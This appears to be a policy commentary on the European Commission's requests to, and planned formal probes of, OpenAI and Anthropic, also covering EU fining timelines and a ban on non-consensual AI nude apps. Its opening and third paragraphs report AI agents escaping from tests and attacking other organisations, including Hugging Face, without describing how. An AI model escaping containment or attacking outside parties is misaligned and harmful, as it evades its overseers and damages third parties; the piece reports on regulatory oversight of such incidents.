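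In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the requests followed advice from the office's panel of scientific experts and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

The law may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during a test, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court disagreed, developers would learn that much of their most dangerous work lay outside the statute, and the fixed powers it grants would be less credible.

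By early December, the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The incidents had not led to any fine five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

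Some of that delay is necessary for a fair procedure, which Anthropic did not get in June. Draft rules from October would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by waiting. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. But the change would also let officials put off a difficult decision for longer. A company that releases a new model every few months may care less about a fine in 2031 than about two weeks off the market now.

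Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the cases could worsen relations. That pressure could make the Commission more reluctant to act, just as fear of China makes Washington more reluctant.

The EU kept to its schedule where the law gave it less discretion. A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The same day, the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But few politicians would defend these apps, and banning them does little to slow a race with China, so opening a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would test the Commission's resolve much better.
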